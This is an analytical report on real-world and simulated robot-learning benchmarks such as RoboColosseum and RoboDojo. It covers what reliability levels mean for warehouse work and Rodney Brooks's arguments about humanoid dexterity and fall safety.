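The newest large test, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), made 5,699 comparisons between models on real robots from 17 September to 28 October, at 124 sites including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. At each site, a tester made up a task with the objects available and wrote an instruction. Two models then attempted the task in turn on the same robot, and the tester judged them without knowing which was which. The models included five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

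The models had no training on the chosen task. The researchers sorted the tasks into six kinds, such as stacking, opening and closing, and handling cloth, and no model completed more than 13 per cent of its attempts at any kind. Robots succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on tasks that testers rated between 1 and 4 out of 10 for difficulty, but only 0.4 per cent of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10.

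Even the 30.7 per cent may overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar tasks. Testers could choose tasks as common as picking up a cup, which the models had probably seen in pre-training. The low scores don't contradict Skild's result for video prompts, because these models worked from written instructions, which also led to poor results on unseen tasks in Skild's experiment.

The general-purpose models did surprisingly well. In 901 direct comparisons with the specialised robot models, they made more progress in 394, made less in 265 and tied in 242. These results come from a much more varied set of places than Playground's, and they support its ranking, which also put general-purpose models first.

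Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the five robot models learned a task from 100 demonstrations recorded on the same robot in the same place. Each model attempted five tasks on each robot, 25 times per task.

| Robot | Best model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 82.4% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 84.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 93.6% |
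| Unitree G1, a humanoid | None | 0% |

With the Franka arm, π0.5 put a mug on a coaster in all 25 attempts, while another model, G0.5, never succeeded. The humanoid failed every task with every model. One task, putting a plate in a rack, is similar to the canteen's job, and the best model met only about a third of the task's criteria.

Partial scores can be much higher than completion rates. When closing a laptop, MolmoAct2, another of the models, got the lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Its partial score was 80 per cent and its completion rate 28 per cent.

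Several of the test's authors, including Jiafei Duan and Haoquan Fang, have an interest in the results because they also developed MolmoAct2, which did best of the five robot models in all six kinds of task when there was no task training. Hiding the models' names from the testers limits how much this could affect the results. Rankings for the cheap SO-101 arm are unreliable. When the researchers split the sites into two random halves, the halves agreed on which of two models was better only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For Franka and YAM, they agreed about 85 per cent of the time.

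#### Harder tasks and unfamiliar scenes

*RoboDojo* (2026), an earlier test, gave π0.5 the same number of demonstrations per task and got a far worse result. It covers 18 tasks on three kinds of two-armed robot, with ten attempts at each and three judges who didn't know which model they were scoring. As of 3 July, π0.5 had the highest success rate of the ten models, at 12.8 per cent. Experienced operators controlling the same robots remotely succeeded every time.

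The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of tasks. At stacking bowls, π0.5 succeeded 60 per cent of the time in RoboDojo and 92 per cent in RoboColosseum, a much smaller gap than the one between the overall averages. But RoboDojo also includes precision jobs, such as plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs. The ten models made 100 attempts at each of those two jobs, and every attempt failed. An average success rate therefore depends heavily on who picked the tasks, and a company that picks its own can largely determine its score.

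RoboDojo's simulated tests include tasks that were not in the training data, although the skills they require were. This is close to what Benaich's claim is about. The best model, again π0.5, completed 1.7 per cent of these tasks, while people controlling the simulated robots completed 80 per cent.

Changing the scene or the task lowers scores in other tests too. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compares twelve policies for humanoids that move around and handle objects, and *X2Real* (2026) tests four policies in simulation. The table shows a leading model from each test. The scores aren't comparable across rows because the tasks differ and RoboDojo's score includes partial credit.

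| Test and model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LocoManiLab*, XR-1 | 80.2% | 25.2% | The task |
| *X2Real*, wall-oss-preview | 53.9% | 34.3% | The test conditions |
| *RoboDojo* simulation, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 22 points | 1.6 points | Objects, clutter, lighting and background |

In LocoManiLab, no policy averaged more than 15.5 per cent in unseen scenes. The X2Real result needs some caution because its authors built the model in that row. Simulated tests can still help rank policies. NVIDIA reports that its simulated leaderboard ranks them in much the same order as RoboArena, which tests policies on real robots at seven academic institutions.

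RoboArena pioneered comparing two anonymous models at many sites. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues found in *RoboArena* that more than 600 such comparisons ranked models more accurately than conventional testing in one place. Their evaluators were volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. A team could improve its own model's ranking by dropping comparisons that were going badly for it. RoboColosseum avoids this by employing up to 30 full-time operators.

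### What a failure rate means at work

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift, or one every 29 seconds. At 99 per cent success, it needs help about ten times. The table assumes that failures are independent, each takes a person five minutes to fix, and no two robots need help at once.

| Success rate | Calls for help per shift | Average time between calls | Shifts with no calls | Robots one person can look after |
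|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5 minutes | Almost none | Fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes | Almost none | 9 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours | 37% | 96 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10 shifts | 90% | 960 |

A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would be worse than useless in this warehouse, because fixing its mistakes would take more than one person's full shift. At 99 per cent, it could save a lot of labour, but somebody would still have to stay in the building. It would need to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time for staff to leave it alone overnight and usually find the work done in the morning.

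Customers rarely publish the success rate they require. The closest thing to a buyer's standard is probably the rate of over 99 per cent in Epoch AI's definition of warehouse picking. Epoch AI believes warehouse robots already reach that level. For homes, it suggests that a robot that is more than 90 per cent reliable at laundry and cleaning could find a large market at around $20,000. The lower figure makes sense because a badly folded shirt wastes a few seconds of its owner's time, while a stopped conveyor can hold up a whole warehouse.

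Academic tests are too small to show that a robot meets the higher standards. π0.5 succeeded with the mug 25 times out of 25, but a robot that fails one time in nine would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Small tests can reveal that a robot is unreliable, but only long records from actual work can show that it is good enough to leave alone, and companies hold most of those records.

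A success rate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. In RoboColosseum, testers stopped one model after a single attempt at a drawer task, and another after nine attempts at a microwave task, because continuing would have been unsafe. A warehouse can tolerate a robot that occasionally drops a box of tissues, but not one that sometimes swings an arm into a shelf.

### Brooks's case against humanoids

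*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Brooks also expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe close to people unless somebody invents new kinds of mechanical system. He has worked on humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of legless humanoids to factories.

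Brooks argues that developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. In a longer essay in September 2025, he wrote that the most important missing data is touch. When a wet mug starts to slip, you feel it and tighten your grip before you could see the mug move. Video doesn't record the force of a grip, so a model that learns from video has to infer it. He also suggests, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

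Hand mechanics are a separate problem. Brooks says most videos of humanoids show a slow pinch grasp. He has seen no demonstration of a robot using several fingers to grasp things it can't see, or to hold and manipulate several small objects at once. People do both when they feel for keys in a pocket full of coins.

Physical Intelligence has produced some of the best evidence against the argument that robots need a sense of touch. The creator of the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult robot challenges, expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but the company's robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

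The robot's use of a key is less impressive as evidence of reliable dexterity. According to Epoch AI, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average across the challenges. The robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key, and the company didn't show it opening other locks. So a robot can do some delicate jobs without a sense of touch, but it may still need one to do them reliably.

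RoboDojo also supports the optimists. People steering the same arms and grippers completed every attempt, so the hardware was good enough for those 18 tasks and the failures came from the software. The humanoid in RoboColosseum was good enough too, since operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task on it, but the five models then failed all 625 attempts. Better training could therefore improve results a lot without new hands. However, researchers can only test a task this way if somebody can demonstrate it on the robot, so these tests leave out the jobs for which grippers are inadequate, and Brooks's prediction covers those jobs too.

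He accepts that dexterity may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic. He sets no measurable threshold, so people could look at the same robots in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right.

#### Falling robots

The safety argument depends less on progress in AI. Industrial robots have a red stop button that cuts power to the motors. A humanoid that balances on two legs may fall over when it loses power, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Rethink had a milder version of this problem with heavy arms that could drop on people, and solved it with a circuit that used the unpowered motors as brakes. Brooks thinks something similar might be possible for legs, but nobody has invented it yet.

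Brooks estimates that a robot's danger rises roughly with the cube of its weight, so a robot twice as heavy would be eight times as dangerous. That looks too steep, because if two robots have the same proportions and one weighs twice as much, it falls with about 2.5 times the energy. But he is right that heavier robots are more dangerous. Many manufacturers are making their humanoids lighter, but a light robot can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed, and helping elderly people is one of the main reasons people give for building humanoids.

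Some of his other criticisms go too far, such as his claim that humanoids haven't demonstrated any practical work. Figure's robots have done real work at BMW's factory. His scepticism about sales forecasts is easier to defend. One chief executive predicted that humanoids would be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Omdia estimates that 13,318 were shipped worldwide in 2025. To reach 13 million by 2030, shipments would have to nearly quadruple every year, and every robot would have to go to an American home.

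One way to deal with falling is to replace legs with wheels. Brooks expects companies to do this, swap many of the five-fingered hands for grippers or suction cups, and keep calling the robots humanoids. If so, he could be right about hands and legs while robots still take on much more of the work people do now.
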